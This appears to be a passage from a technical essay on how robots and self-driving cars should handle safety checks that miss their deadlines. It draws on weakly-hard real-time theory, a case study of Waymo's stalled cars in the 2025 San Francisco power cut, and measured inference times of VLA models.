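Braking by default when a check is late also makes the arm lurch. Suppose the checks finish late once in a hundred 50 ms periods, or every five seconds on average. If the arm brakes evenly and takes 100 ms to stop, braking for one period halves its speed. Lurching this often is safe but irritating, and the arm's owner will soon want a different default.

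The alternative is to proceed unchecked. Many systems do this without anyone having chosen it, as when actuators reuse the last command. Other designers choose it deliberately. The D3 example lets a car's planner continue without late traffic-light information, and at least one published safety filter sends the model's command unfiltered when its calculation has no solution. Step 2 is a demanding test for this kind of default. If proceeding is safe whatever the check would have found, the check was unnecessary at that moment, as can happen when the arm is moving slowly and nobody is within reach. But the designer then needs evidence about the current scene from something other than the unfinished check.

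### Machines that cannot simply stop

An aircraft cannot stop in the air, and a two-legged robot that freezes in mid-step may fall over. If every action the machine could take might be dangerous without the verdict, step 2 fails and the check keeps its hard deadline. A designer can sometimes avoid this by adding a fallback controller that flies the aircraft level or puts the robot's foot down. The fallback then has to meet the hard deadline instead, and its action may be safe only for a while, since an aircraft flying level can still hit a mountain.

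If no answer arrives, the natural candidate for a default is whatever the machine would do if the check answered "unsafe". Any useful check that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" already has such an action, but the action can serve as a default only if it is safe even when there is no danger. Stopping a slow arm usually meets this requirement, but an emergency swerve doesn't, because it may send the car into another vehicle. Avoiding one danger can lead a car into another. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a notice published by the US road-safety regulator, states that Waymo's cars could drive at speed into freeway construction zones, in some cases because the software wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards.

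A safety filter is different because it calculates the safe command itself. If the calculation doesn't finish, the machine has no corrected command. The arm can brake without the filter's result, which is the only reason the filter can be late there. A walking robot may have no such fallback, because the filter may be calculating the only step that prevents a fall.

Even a factory robot may be unsafe to stop at some moments. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, an article for the automation industry, warns that stopping can create new risks when a robot loses its authorisation to act partway through a task. He wants engineers to define approved ways to end an action and to test them by withdrawing authorisation at random points. The same test would suit a missing verdict. A rule that reads only "on timeout, stop" doesn't specify what the robot's gripper should do. The gripper needs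 to stay closed by default if the arm is holding a heavy part above the table, but it probably needs to open if it has closed on a worker's sleeve.

### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes sent requests to remote human assistants to confirm their choices, and these requests piled up.

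Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. A car that has asked for confirmation waits until an assistant answers. This is a blocking check whose default action is to stay stopped, and Waymo mentions no limit on the wait. The arrangement worked for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual volume and answers slowed, so some cars sat at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

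Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the cars in the rest. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops for other reasons, such as ordinary congestion, so it is an upper limit on the long stops that unanswered requests caused. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reported that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it evidently counted stops rather than cars, since only 829 cars were there.

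SFCTA reports that at least three of the waiting Waymo cars hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency workers 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco, which covered a City Hall hearing in March 2026. Waymo said at the hearing that it had about 70 remote assistants, spread across Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines.

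Waiting thirty seconds for a person to answer is a sensible default for one car at one junction. It failed here partly because the cars shared a limited supply of assistants. Suppose assistants can answer 20 requests a minute and 22 arrive. After half an hour, 60 cars are waiting, and the newest will wait three minutes. Even a small surge can cause this if it lasts. The power cut also made each wait more harmful because it congested the streets while also producing the requests. Testing the default on one car on an ordinary day would have revealed neither problem.

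Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations out of caution during its early deployment and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. In December it promised a software update that would tell the cars about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". By the end of January, Waymo had an internal alert for sudden increases in requests and could mark a region as blacked out, which reduces the number of requests the cars make there. Marking a region is in effect a skip rule, because it lets cars omit some confirmations when the company already knows why the signals are dark. The rule is reasonable if the confirmation mostly serves to check whether a signal is out, but less reassuring if the assistant sometimes notices a fire engine or a police officer that the car has missed. Waymo's filing contains no test results on how often the assistant does so.

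Cars can also move too soon. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a recall that Waymo reported to regulators ten days before the power cut. Cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again before the bus had turned off its lights or pulled in its stop arm. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in November 2026, in part because they failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Police directed traffic by hand during the power cut, so a car that crosses dark junctions more readily needs to recognise an officer telling it to stop, though the defect may be unrelated to the blackout update.

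A stopped car does not stay safe indefinitely. In July 2026, robotaxis idling in holiday gridlock in San Francisco ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). A default action therefore needs its own time limit and a second action for when that limit expires. For example, a car waiting for confirmation might pull over after a minute, while it still has enough charge and space.

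### The case for making every safety check hard

*A Neurodynamic Approach for Real Time Scheduling* (Guo and Baruah, 2016) describes the strict view that any missed deadline in a hard real-time system is equivalent to a catastrophic failure. There is a good case for applying this view to every safety check. To let a check be late, the designer must show that the default is safe in every state where it might begin and for as long as it might last. That can be harder than showing that the check finishes on time. Waymo had far more driving experience than most robot makers can hope for, and its default still failed in a way that seems obvious in hindsight. Engineers who have let one check miss its deadline also tend to grant the next exception more easily, and they might not revisit the first one when conditions change.

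The strict view also has a drawback. Guo and Baruah note that hard real-time systems are highly predictable but rest on pessimistic assumptions, which make them inflexible. Suppose the arm's VLA model has a worst-case execution time of 120 ms. If every check must finish in every period, the period has to be at least 5 + 120 + 3 + 8 = 136 ms. A hand that appears just after one image might then wait 272 ms for a stop command, but the hazard at 1.0 m/s allows only 200 ms. The designer could restore safety by buying a faster computer or limiting the arm to about 0.8 m/s. If braking were a proven default, the same arm could keep its 50 ms period and move at almost 1.5 m/s with the same protection.

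Calling a deadline hard also doesn't make a slow check faster. The vision-language judge takes 900 ms, and a human assistant has no worst-case execution time. A designer who allowed only checks with guaranteed deadlines would have to leave both out, and the machine would miss any dangers that only those two can detect.

These replies work only where someone has shown that the default is safe, so the strict view is the right starting point. A safety check has a hard deadline until the designer shows that its default is safe, and the deadline becomes hard again in any state that the demonstration doesn't cover.

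### The arm's checks, classified

The table assumes that the designer has shown that braking is safe throughout the arm's normal work and has capped its speed just below 1.5 m/s. The command limits and the filter are firm, because a new image arrives at 50 ms and makes a verdict on the old command worthless. The detector is soft, since a late alarm can still keep the arm stopped. The judge is soft for a similar reason, and the arm slows down if the judge returns no answer. Only the watchdog is hard, because it has no backup.

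The arm may not carry out an unchecked command under any of these labels. If the designer replaced braking with "send the command anyway", the filter and the command limits would become hard, since the arm could injure the worker's hand after a single missing verdict. The detector would also become hard, unless the designer could show that the remaining checks still work on unfamiliar images.

| Check | Blocking? | Default action if no verdict arrives | Deadline | Class |
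|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command limits | Yes | Withhold the command and brake | 50 ms after the image | Firm |
| Safety filter | Yes | Withhold the command and brake | 50 ms after the image | Firm |
| Detector of unfamiliar inputs | Yes | Withhold the command and brake | 50 ms after the image | Soft |
| Vision-language judge | No | Slow to 0.5 m/s until a verdict arrives | 2 s after its last verdict | Soft |
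| Watchdog timer | No, it triggers the brakes when no approved command arrives | None | 50 ms after the image | Hard |

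## How many checks in a row may be missed

Four of the arm's five checks may now finish late, because the arm brakes or slows down when a verdict is missing. Their designer still has to decide how often they may be late. A check that runs alongside the arm can't keep missing verdicts indefinitely, and an owner who is tired of the lurching will ask whether the arm could keep going through one or two missing verdicts. Real-time researchers have worked for thirty years on a closely related problem that concerns controllers rather than checks.

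### Rules that count misses

A percentage is a poor limit on missed deadlines. A check that misses 1% of 10,000 deadlines could miss 100 in a row, which at 20 Hz would leave the arm unwatched for five seconds. In 1995, Hamdaoui and Ramanathan proposed applying the limit to a short moving window of deadlines instead. Their scheduler made violations of this limit rarer in simulation but did not guarantee that it would be met, according to *Toward Practical Weakly Hard Real-Time Systems* (Choi, Kim and Zhu). *Weakly hard real-time systems* (Bernat, Burns and Llamosi, 2001) turned the idea into a theory of systems that may miss deadlines only in a known and predictable way.

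They defined four kinds of limit on any $k$ consecutive runs: a maximum number of misses, a minimum number of successes, a maximum number of misses in a row, and a minimum number of successes in a row. Most later work uses the maximum number of misses, $m$, and writes the limit as $(m,k)$. Liu's rule that at most one in five consecutive control computations may be late is a (1,5) limit. A ban on three misses in a row is a (2,3) limit, and a deadline that allows no misses is a (0,1) limit.

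The length of the window matters as well as the ratio. Both (1,5) and (2,10) allow one miss in five on average, but (1,5) guarantees at least four successes between misses, while (2,10) allows two misses in a row.

Hamdaoui and Ramanathan used $m$ to count the deadlines met, and some researchers still do. A limit of (2,20) allows two misses if $m$ counts misses, and eighteen if it counts deadlines met. Anyone who copies a limit from a paper into a skip rule needs to check which convention the paper uses.

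A limit also needs a scheduler that enforces it. Choi and colleagues give an example with two tasks on one processor. One task needs 6 units of time in every 11 and may miss two deadlines in four. The other needs 4 units in every 7 and may miss four in seven. Meeting every deadline would take 112% of the processor, but meeting only the required ones would take 52%. But if either task always has priority, one of them eventually exceeds its limit. Their scheduler avoids this by giving a task higher priority when it has met few deadlines recently. A rule for skipping checks needs a similar count of recent misses, so that a check with no misses left runs before other work.

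### What the software does after a miss

The number of misses a machine can survive depends on what the software does with the late computation and what it sends to the motors in the meantime. *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (Vreman, Pazzaglia and colleagues, 2021) describes two common ways to treat the late computation. Under the kill strategy, the software stops it at the deadline and starts again with fresh data. Under skip-next, the software lets it finish and waits until the following period to start a new run.

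Most of the theory assumes that late runs are killed, because a killed run has the same effect as a lost network packet, which control theorists had already studied. But in *A Controller Synthesis Framework for Weakly-Hard Control Systems*, Seidel, Maggio and Allgöwer (2026) point out that common operating systems don't kill late runs by default. To kill them, a programmer has to add time checks and a reset, which use processor time when it is already short. Many controllers check the time only after finishing a run, which amounts to skip-next.

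When the robot arm's VLA model takes 40 ms, the whole cycle takes 56 ms, which is 6 ms longer than the 50 ms period. Under skip-next, the next run doesn't start until 100 ms, so the arm loses a whole period. Under kill, the arm loses an almost finished command but starts on a new image at 50 ms. Killing is better if the model is slow once. If the model stays slow for ten periods, killing produces no commands for half a second, while skip-next produces one every 100 ms.

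After a missed deadline, the software can hold the last motor command or send zero. Vreman, Cervin and Maggio (2021), in *Stability and Performance Analysis of Control Systems*, tested both on a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a rotating arm has to keep balanced upright. They made the controller miss 20 deadlines in a row, over 0.2 seconds, and repeated the experiment 500 times for each combination of strategies. The table shows the peak cost, which combines the pendulum's deviation with the motor's effort, as a multiple of the normal cost.

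| | Kill | Skip-next |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last command | 34 | 44 |
| Send zero | 4.0 | 3.7 |

Holding did badly because a constant push drives an unstable pendulum further from upright. In simulations of more than 130 industrial processes, the result mostly reversed. These processes are stable on their own but face slowly changing disturbances, so the last command was usually still roughly right, and holding it sped up recovery. In both cases, the choice between holding and zeroing mattered much more than the choice between killing and skipping.

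For the arm, the better choice depends on whether a command sets a speed or a motor torque. A speed of zero stops the arm, but a torque of zero may let it fall under its own weight.

### Proving that a controller survives its misses

Suppose a vector $x$ contains the machine's errors in position and speed, along with the controller's internal values. For a linear controller and machine, each period multiplies $x$ by a matrix, which is $A_H$ after an on-time run and $A_M$ after a miss. A sequence of hits and misses is then a product of these matrices. The machine is stable if every sequence that the limit allows eventually shrinks any error to zero. Researchers test this with the joint spectral radius,

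$$\rho = \lim_{n \to \infty} \max \lVert A_n \cdots A_2 A_1 \rVert^{1/n},$$

where each $A_i$ is one of the two matrices and the maximum covers all the allowed sequences. It is the fastest average growth per period that any of them can produce, so the machine is stable if $\rho < 1$. Maggio, Hamann and colleagues (2020), in *Control-System Stability Under Consecutive Deadline Misses Constraints*, used this test to find how many consecutive misses a controller can survive when nobody designed it to expect any.

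A simple example can use a single number in place of each matrix. Suppose an on-time run multiplies the error by 0.8 and a miss multiplies it by 1.3. Ten periods with four misses multiply the error by $0.8^6 \times 1.3^4 \approx 0.75$, so it shrinks. With five misses the factor is about 1.22, and the error can grow without limit. The machine is therefore stable under (4,10) but not under (5,10).

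A stable system can still be unsafe, however. If the four misses come in a row, the error grows by a factor of 2.9 before it starts to shrink. A 2 cm error becomes almost 6 cm, enough to reach a worker's hand 5 cm away. Vreman, Cervin and Maggio make the same argument about performance, since their pendulum could stay up while its measured performance became 44 times worse than normal.

In a real machine the order of the misses matters too, and fewer misses can do more harm. Seidel and colleagues ran a standard controller every 5 ms on a Furuta pendulum under a (3,5) limit, stopping any run that was late and keeping the last command in place. When the controller missed every deadline the limit allowed, the pendulum stayed near upright 52% of the time. When each permitted miss occurred with a probability of one half, it stayed near upright only 23% of the time. Controllers that Seidel and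 colleagues had designed for the (3,5) limit kept the pendulum up at least 99% of the time in both tests.

With zeroing and a limit of (7,10), the standard controller reached only 18% at the highest miss rate, compared with 95% and 97% for two controllers designed for that limit. An older controller reached 96%, although the researchers' method could not prove it stable. So an ordinary controller may tolerate many misses, but its designer can't assume this without testing.

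Fixed limits can also be too pessimistic. Gaukler, Rheinfels and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence Rate Abstractions for Weakly-Hard Real-Time Control*, describe a machine that normally misses one deadline in ten, with rare, short episodes of four in ten. An analysis based on the worst case, (4,10), has to allow for an episode that never ends, so it cannot show that the machine is stable. Gaukler and colleagues instead keep a "damage counter", a number that is always at least as large as the true error. It rises when there are many misses and falls when there are few. A skip rule could use such a counter to forbid further misses while the number is high.

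All these proofs need a mathematical description of how fast errors grow and shrink. Engineers seldom have one for a VLA model, and often can't show that the arm would be stable even if the model were never late, so they have to find the arm's tolerance for late outputs by experiment.

### A vehicle that missed six deadlines in ten

Choi and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on a self-driving vehicle. A control task sent it steering and throttle commands at 20 Hz, the same rate as the arm's, and the researchers made the task miss a set number of deadlines in every ten periods.

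| Misses in every 10 periods | Result |
|---|---|
| 0, 2, 4 or 6 | Success |
| 8 | Failure: the journey took too long |
| 9 | Failure: too long, and too far from the path |

The paper reports no results for seven misses. The experiment illustrates well how much a controller can tolerate, but "success" meant that the vehicle arrived within 125 seconds and strayed from its path by no more than 5 m on average. On a public road, straying 5 m would put a car in the wrong lane or on the pavement, so the limit for safe driving could be well below six misses in a row.

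Allowing misses may even improve control, as Lipari and Palopoli note. Meeting every deadline may require a long period between runs, so a designer who accepts a few misses can run the controller more often.

Controllers can tolerate misses because a vehicle's inertia keeps one stale command from moving it far off course, and the next command corrects the error. This reason doesn't apply to checks, which correct nothing by themselves. If the filter misses a command that drives the gripper into a hand, checking the next command can't undo the injury. The number of misses allowed for a check therefore has to be based on the danger it guards against, and the calculation differs for blocking and non-blocking checks.

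### The limit for a non-blocking check

A non-blocking check can miss a run if the danger will still be there when it next looks. Suppose such a check starts every $T$ and delivers its verdict within $R$ of starting. In the worst case, a fault begins just after one run has read its image. The next run starts $T$ later. If that run and the ones after it make $m$ consecutive misses, the first successful run starts $(m+1)T$ after the fault began, so the delay before detection is at most

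$$(m+1)T + R.$$

If $D$ is the time available for detection, the check may miss at most

$$m = \left\lfloor \frac{D - R}{T} \right\rfloor - 1$$

runs in a row. A negative answer means that the check is too slow even if it never misses.

Suppose the designer moves the arm's detector of unfamiliar inputs to a second processor, where it starts a check every 50 ms and finishes it within 20 ms. With the hand 0.30 m away, the time available for detection is 200 ms, 100 ms or 50 ms, depending on the arm's speed.

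| Consecutive misses | Longest delay | 200 ms (1.0 m/s) | 100 ms (1.5 m/s) | 50 ms (2.0 m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 ms | In time | In time | Too late |
| 1 | 120 ms | In time | Too late | Too late |
| 2 | 170 ms | In time | Too late | Too late |
| 3 | 220 ms | Too late | Too late | Too late |

The detector may miss two runs in a row at 1.0 m/s and none at 1.5 m/s. At 2.0 m/s it can't protect the hand. The safety expiration time allowed three, one and zero skipped periods at these speeds. The detector's limits are stricter because they include the wait for the next run and the time the detector needs to answer.

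*A SysML v2 Domain Library for ROS2 Robot Architectures* (2026) proves a similar bound for a monitor that looks for missing connections between a robot's software components. The monitor reports a violation within $\delta + h + \eta$, where $\delta$ is the time a change needs to become visible, $h$ is the largest gap between samples and $\eta$ is the reporting delay. For the arm, $m$ consecutive misses increase $h$ to $(m+1)T$. The proof requires that the violation persist and that the monitor get complete information when it samples. Without complete information, the monitor could answer "unknown" indefinitely, and the delay would have no limit.

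The arm's formula depends on similar conditions. A hand that crosses the danger zone in 40 ms may enter and leave between two runs of the detector. If the detector fails to recognise the danger on its first run, each further attempt adds at least 50 ms. Requiring two alarms in a row also adds 50 ms, which reduces the permitted misses at 1.0 m/s from two to one.

The formula also assumes that the software kills late runs. Under skip-next, a late verdict may be based on an image from before the fault. Suppose a run reads its image just before the fault begins, misses two deadlines and finishes in its third period. The next run's image shows the fault, but that run is just as late. Detection then takes up to 300 ms instead of 170 ms, although no more than two periods in a row pass without a verdict. A designer who uses skip-next should therefore measure the age of the newest image with a verdict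 instead of counting missed deadlines.

### The limit for a blocking check

If the arm brakes whenever the filter is late, the filter may miss any number of checks in a row. A designer who wants the arm to proceed instead must limit the harm that unchecked commands can do before the filter next checks one.

Suppose the arm is moving towards a stationary hand at speed $v$, and the unchecked commands accelerate it towards the hand as hard as the motors allow. If the arm can accelerate and brake at the same rate $a$, then after $\tau$ seconds of unchecked motion it will stop at a distance of

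$$d = v\tau + \tfrac{1}{2}a\tau^2 + \frac{(v + a\tau)^2}{2a}$$

from where it started. An arm that brakes evenly from 1.0 m/s in 100 ms has $a$ = 10 m/s², and each unchecked command lasts 50 ms. The last column assumes that the command limits always run and keep the speed to 1.5 m/s.

| Unchecked commands in a row | Distance, no speed limit | Distance, 1.5 m/s limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 cm | 5 cm |
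| 1 | 17.5 cm | 17.5 cm |
| 2 | 35 cm | 25 cm |
| 3 | 57.5 cm | 32.5 cm |

If the hand is 30 cm away, the arm can safely execute one unchecked command without a speed limit and two with it. Skipping the command limits would save less than 0.1 ms, and the other checks can be skipped only when these limits are in place.

The filter's safety distance must also allow for missed verdicts. At 1.0 m/s, a filter that always runs can let the arm come within about 5 cm of an obstacle. If the skip rule allows two missed verdicts in a row, the filter must keep the arm at least 25 cm away at that speed, even when it runs on time. The arm will then have to work more slowly near people, which may delay the work more than braking each time the filter is late.

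A single unchecked command to close the gripper could crush a finger, however far the arm is from a collision, so the filter must check every gripper command unless something else limits the force. The distances in the table are also too short if the person's hand is moving towards the arm.

### Bursts

Whichever calculation sets the limit, the designer needs to know how often the system will exceed it, and an average miss rate is not enough to show this. At 20 Hz, the arm has 72,000 periods an hour. If 1% of runs miss their deadlines and the misses are independent, the probability that a given three consecutive runs all miss is $0.01^3$, or one in a million, which works out to about once every 14 hours.

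Misses are often not independent, because whatever slowed the model in one period, such as a crowded scene, is usually still there in the next. Suppose the overall miss rate is still 1%, but half of all misses are followed by another. The probability of three misses in a row becomes $0.01 \times 0.5 \times 0.5$, or one in 400, so it happens about 180 times an hour.

| Misses in a row | Independent | Half of all misses followed by another |
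|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 times an hour | 360 times an hour |
| 3 | once in 14 hours | 180 times an hour |
| 4 | once in 58 days | 90 times an hour |
| 5 | once in 16 years | 45 times an hour |

These figures count a run of four misses as two overlapping runs of three. Counting each burst once halves the figures in the last column, so the arm would have about 90 separate bursts of three or more misses every hour. At 1.0 m/s, where its detector may miss only two checks in a row, the arm would exceed the limit every 40 seconds on average. A log that recorded only the miss rate would show the same 1% in both cases.

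Controllers and checks also recover differently after a burst of misses. Vreman, Cervin and Maggio simulated bursts of ten misses on their industrial processes. Some needed about 20 on-time periods before control returned to normal, and others needed more. A second burst before then would start from a larger error, so the researchers proposed a limit that specifies both the longest burst and the number of successes that must follow it. A non-blocking check needs no recovery time because one successful run on the current scene resets the count of misses.

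### Skipping the controller to make time for the checks

Controllers often tolerate missed deadlines better than checks do, so when there isn't time for both, a designer could skip a controller update and run the checks. *Leveraging Weakly-hard Constraints for Improving System Fault Tolerance* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to soft errors, which are temporary hardware faults that can be caused by radiation, for example. Software can detect them with built-in tests or by running a task twice and comparing the results. Liang and colleagues assumed that the tests would catch 70% of errors and that running the task twice would catch all of them. After an error, the task has to run again.

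In one small example, a controller shares a processor with three other tasks. The processor has time to run the controller twice in every period, but not to run it a third time when the two results disagree. The designer can use this check if the controller may miss two deadlines in ten, but not if it must meet every deadline.

Liang and colleagues then tried the method on 50 made-up sets of eight tasks. They measured error coverage, the probability that an error is detected or strikes while the processor is idle. When the tasks used less than 40% of the processor, coverage reached 100% whether or not misses were allowed. Allowing misses helped most on moderately busy processors, where it raised the coverage the designer could achieve to around 70% at a load of 70% and around 50% at a load of 80%. At a load of 90%, neither approach achieved meaningful coverage.

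*REPOSE* (Banerjee and Hasan, 2026) applies the idea to security. It considers an attacker who tampers with a control task through shared resources such as the processor's cache. When a detector raises an alarm, REPOSE can clean the resources the task was using, restart the task, or do both. It first checks whether every affected task would either still meet its deadline or have a permitted miss left. If no option passes this check, it alerts an administrator.

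Banerjee and Hasan report that, with the processor 80% busy, overhead is 0.06% when tasks may miss some deadlines and 29% when they may miss none. Overhead here means lost feasibility, or how often a security operation would not fit within the tasks' timing limits, rather than a share of processor time. The researchers generated 5,000 sets of ten tasks on a single processor core, all of which met their deadlines before the security work was added. In their main comparison, a task could miss two deadlines in 20 and already missed 5% of them in normal operation.

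The difference is impressive, but much of it follows from the assumptions. More work will always fit if some deadlines no longer count, and the simulation rested on the assumption that the machines could safely miss them. REPOSE also starts only after an alarm, and Banerjee and Hasan assume that the detector works. The 0.06% is therefore the overhead of an occasional response, not of a check that runs every 50 ms. In a separate simulation of two masses joined by springs, the least demanding operation, cleaning the resources, left the system in an unsafe state when used alone. The system recovered fully only when REPOSE also restarted the task.

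The arm could use the same exchange. Skipping one call to the VLA model frees 30 ms, enough for three runs of the 8 ms detector. The arm would repeat its previous command for one period, after the filter rechecked it in case the hand had moved. But all 30 ms become free in the same period, so they can't give a blocking check 8 ms in each of the next three periods. They are more useful for a non-blocking check that can wait for a gap.

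## Measuring how long the learned model takes

The robot arm's VLA model usually takes 30 ms and sometimes 40 ms or more. These figures are invented, so the designer of a real arm has to measure how long its model takes. The rest of the control loop takes 16 ms of each 50 ms period, which leaves 34 ms for the model. The designer needs to know how often the model exceeds that limit, and by how much.

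### Networks with a proven time limit

A neural network of fixed size does nearly the same arithmetic whatever its input, so its running time should be predictable. Pearce, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems*, proved a time limit for a small network that steers a model racing car. Their tool, Keras2C, converts a trained network into simple C code in which every loop repeats a fixed number of times. The code runs on Patmos, a processor designed for predictable timing. An analysis program calculates the true WCET, the longest time any path through the code could take, without running the network.

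The car's network has 24,320 connections. On a 50 MHz Patmos processor, its worst-case execution time (WCET) is 82.83 ms, which meets the car's 100 ms deadline. The proof that it meets the deadline depends on fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point. With ordinary floating-point arithmetic, whose timing is harder to predict, the WCET bound rises to 3,235 ms.

VLA models are far too large for this method at present. One widely used model, π0.5, has about 4 billion parameters. It runs on a GPU, the processor that does most of the arithmetic in large models, and depends on an operating system and other software. Pearce and colleagues explain that such software makes a timing proof very difficult even for small networks, so most engineers measure the running time instead.

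They also timed the car's network themselves, running it a million times on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. They compared their own code with TensorFlow Lite, a popular tool for running networks on small devices.

| Software | Average | Longest of a million runs |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow Lite | 0.096 ms | 2.269 ms |
| Keras2C | 0.98 ms | 1.401 ms |

TensorFlow Lite was ten times faster on average, but its slowest run took longer. Its slowest run with a network of only nine connections took even longer, at 15.1 ms. Nine connections can't account for the delay, so it must have come from the surrounding software or the operating system. Pearce and colleagues wrongly label these measured maxima "WCET" (worst-case execution time), and they left out TensorFlow Lite's first 100 runs because it starts slowly.

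### Why the time varies

In *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Wang and Shi (2022) timed eleven programs from a self-driving car's software and reported each program's mean time and range, the difference between its slowest and fastest runs. LaneNet, a network that finds lane markings, had a mean of 82 ms and a range of 282 ms. More than 95% of its runs took less than 160 ms, but the slowest took about 340 ms.

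Much of the variation depended on what was in the camera image. The object detector Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that might contain an object and then examines them. The time it spent processing the network's output correlated at 0.98 with the number of objects it found. YOLOv3's timing varied much less because it always considers the same number of regions. A detector like Faster R-CNN is therefore slowest in crowded scenes, where a late answer is likely to do the most harm.

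A model may also run faster because it is detecting less. When Liu and colleagues added artificial rain to the images, PINet, another lane detector, found fewer candidate lane markings, so its mean time fell from 229 ms in dry weather to 190 ms in the heaviest rain.

Other programs on the same computer also cause delays. The standard deviation of YOLOv3's running time was 2% of the mean when it ran alone, and about 15% when another model was running too. GPU jobs generally can't be interrupted, so a short urgent job may have to wait for a long one to finish. PINet varied by about 30% whether or not another model was running, probably because most of its variation came from its own processing of lane markings. The delivery of camera images also became less regular as more programs subscribed to them.

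VLA models add a further cause, which is how they generate actions. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-HWBench*, approximate the time for this stage as

$$T_{action} \approx N t,$$

where $N$ is the number of steps and $t$ is the time per step. Many models, including π0.5, start from random numbers and refine a whole action chunk in a fixed number of steps, so $N$ doesn't change. Others write their actions one token at a time, sometimes after a passage of written reasoning, and for some of these $N$ depends on the scene.

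An engineer who tests a model on only one image can easily miss how much its running time varies between images. Xu and colleagues ran a token-generating version of MolmoAct2 many times on one image, and 90% of the calls took between 1,271 and 1,281 ms. They then used 24 images from a single robot task, with slightly different software settings, and the typical time per image varied by 122%. For π0.5, the variation between images was 2%.

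The work before the network starts also takes time. A processor has to resize the images and prepare the instruction, and Xu and colleagues found that this took 12% of a call to GR00T N1.7, a VLA model from Nvidia. Its share rose to 39% after they sped up the rest of the call. About a third of this preparation time was spent waking parts of the processor that had gone to sleep while the GPU was working.

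Memory speed matters because the computer must reread the model's weights at each step. In *Beyond LLM Serving*, Jung, Moon and colleagues (2027) slowed the memory of a Jetson Thor, an Nvidia computer for robots, to about a sixth of its normal speed. The parts of the models then took 3.3 to 4.7 times as long to run. A robot that lowers its clock speeds to save power could therefore miss deadlines it always met in the laboratory.

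Some software compiles a model the first time it runs, and may compile it again when the input changes size. One of the models that Jung and colleagues tested needed a separately compiled version for each length of instruction, so they ran every instruction once before the experiment. If a worker typed an instruction of a new length, the model might pause for a long time to compile while the arm was already moving.

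### What the published times leave out

Four recent papers give times for VLA models, but they report different statistics. Two of them appear above. Of the other two, *DEFLECT* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) times π0.5 on three GPUs, and *LiteVLA-H* (Williams, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents a small model for drones.

| Source | Models and computer | Time per call | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
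| Xu and colleagues | 18 models, Jetson AGX Thor | 77 ms to 6.3 s | Median, with 5th and 95th percentiles |
| Jung and colleagues | 4 models, RTX 4090 | 117 to 396 ms | Not stated |
| Jung and colleagues | 4 models, RTX 4090, including communication | 136 to 443 ms | Average of the slowest call in each episode |
| Zhu and colleagues | π0.5 on RTX 5090, 4090 and 5070 | 57.1, 78.8 and 152.0 ms | Not stated |
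| Williams and colleagues | LiteVLA-H, Jetson AGX Orin | 50.65 ms for an action, 149.90 ms for a caption | Mean |

None of the four gives a 99th percentile or the longest time over all calls, so their figures can't show whether VLA models are sometimes much slower than their mean, as the D3 driving system is. Its 99th-percentile perception time was 3.3 times the mean.

The 95th percentiles from Xu and colleagues come closest. But a robot that calls its model 20 times a second exceeds the 95th percentile about once a second. Xu and colleagues also discarded 20 warm-up calls and timed only 20 to 100, all on one image. Even so, some models' times varied a good deal. OpenVLA-OFT had a median of 250 ms and a 95th percentile of 360 ms on the Jetson. On an AMD computer it was slower but much steadier, with 90% of calls between 492 and 498 ms.

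Jung and colleagues ran 43,200 simulated robot episodes, mostly to learn how delay affects success at the task. To set the robot's timing, they recorded the slowest call to the model in each of a set of episodes, averaged these maxima and added 50%, a margin they chose rather than derived. They describe the average as a worst-case time, but it must be lower than the longest time they recorded unless every episode had the same maximum. They timed single calls on random inputs instead of camera images.

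Zhu and colleagues found that the same model took 2.7 times as long on the slowest GPU as on the fastest. Using one camera instead of three saved no time (61.2 ms against 61.1 ms), because the software fills the missing views with black images and processes them anyway. This wastes computation but keeps the time constant. At 30 Hz, they round 57.1 ms up to a delay of two control periods. Any call longer than 66.7 ms would take three, and a single figure can't show how often that happens.

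LiteVLA-H uses one model for two jobs. It produces an action token in 50.65 ms, slightly too slow for a 50 ms period, and a one-sentence description of the scene in 149.90 ms. Williams and colleagues say that each extra token takes about 1.4 ms. At that rate, the description would need about 70 more tokens than the action, which would make it a long sentence. Yet a three-sentence description with an action cue took only 15 ms longer than the one-sentence description, the equivalent of about ten tokens. Something other than the number of tokens must be slowing the descriptions. The timings start from a prepared image, so they exclude the time the camera takes.

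A published time is thus a poor guide to how fast a model will run on another robot. For π0.5 alone, Xu and colleagues report 781 ms on the AMD computer, 405 ms on the Jetson, and 44 ms on the same Jetson after optimisation, with shorter action chunks and fewer images. That 44 ms is the fastest call in any of the four papers, so the 30 ms invented for the arm is optimistic. A real arm running one of these models would probably need action chunks to receive a command every 50 ms.

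### A safety filter slower than its controller

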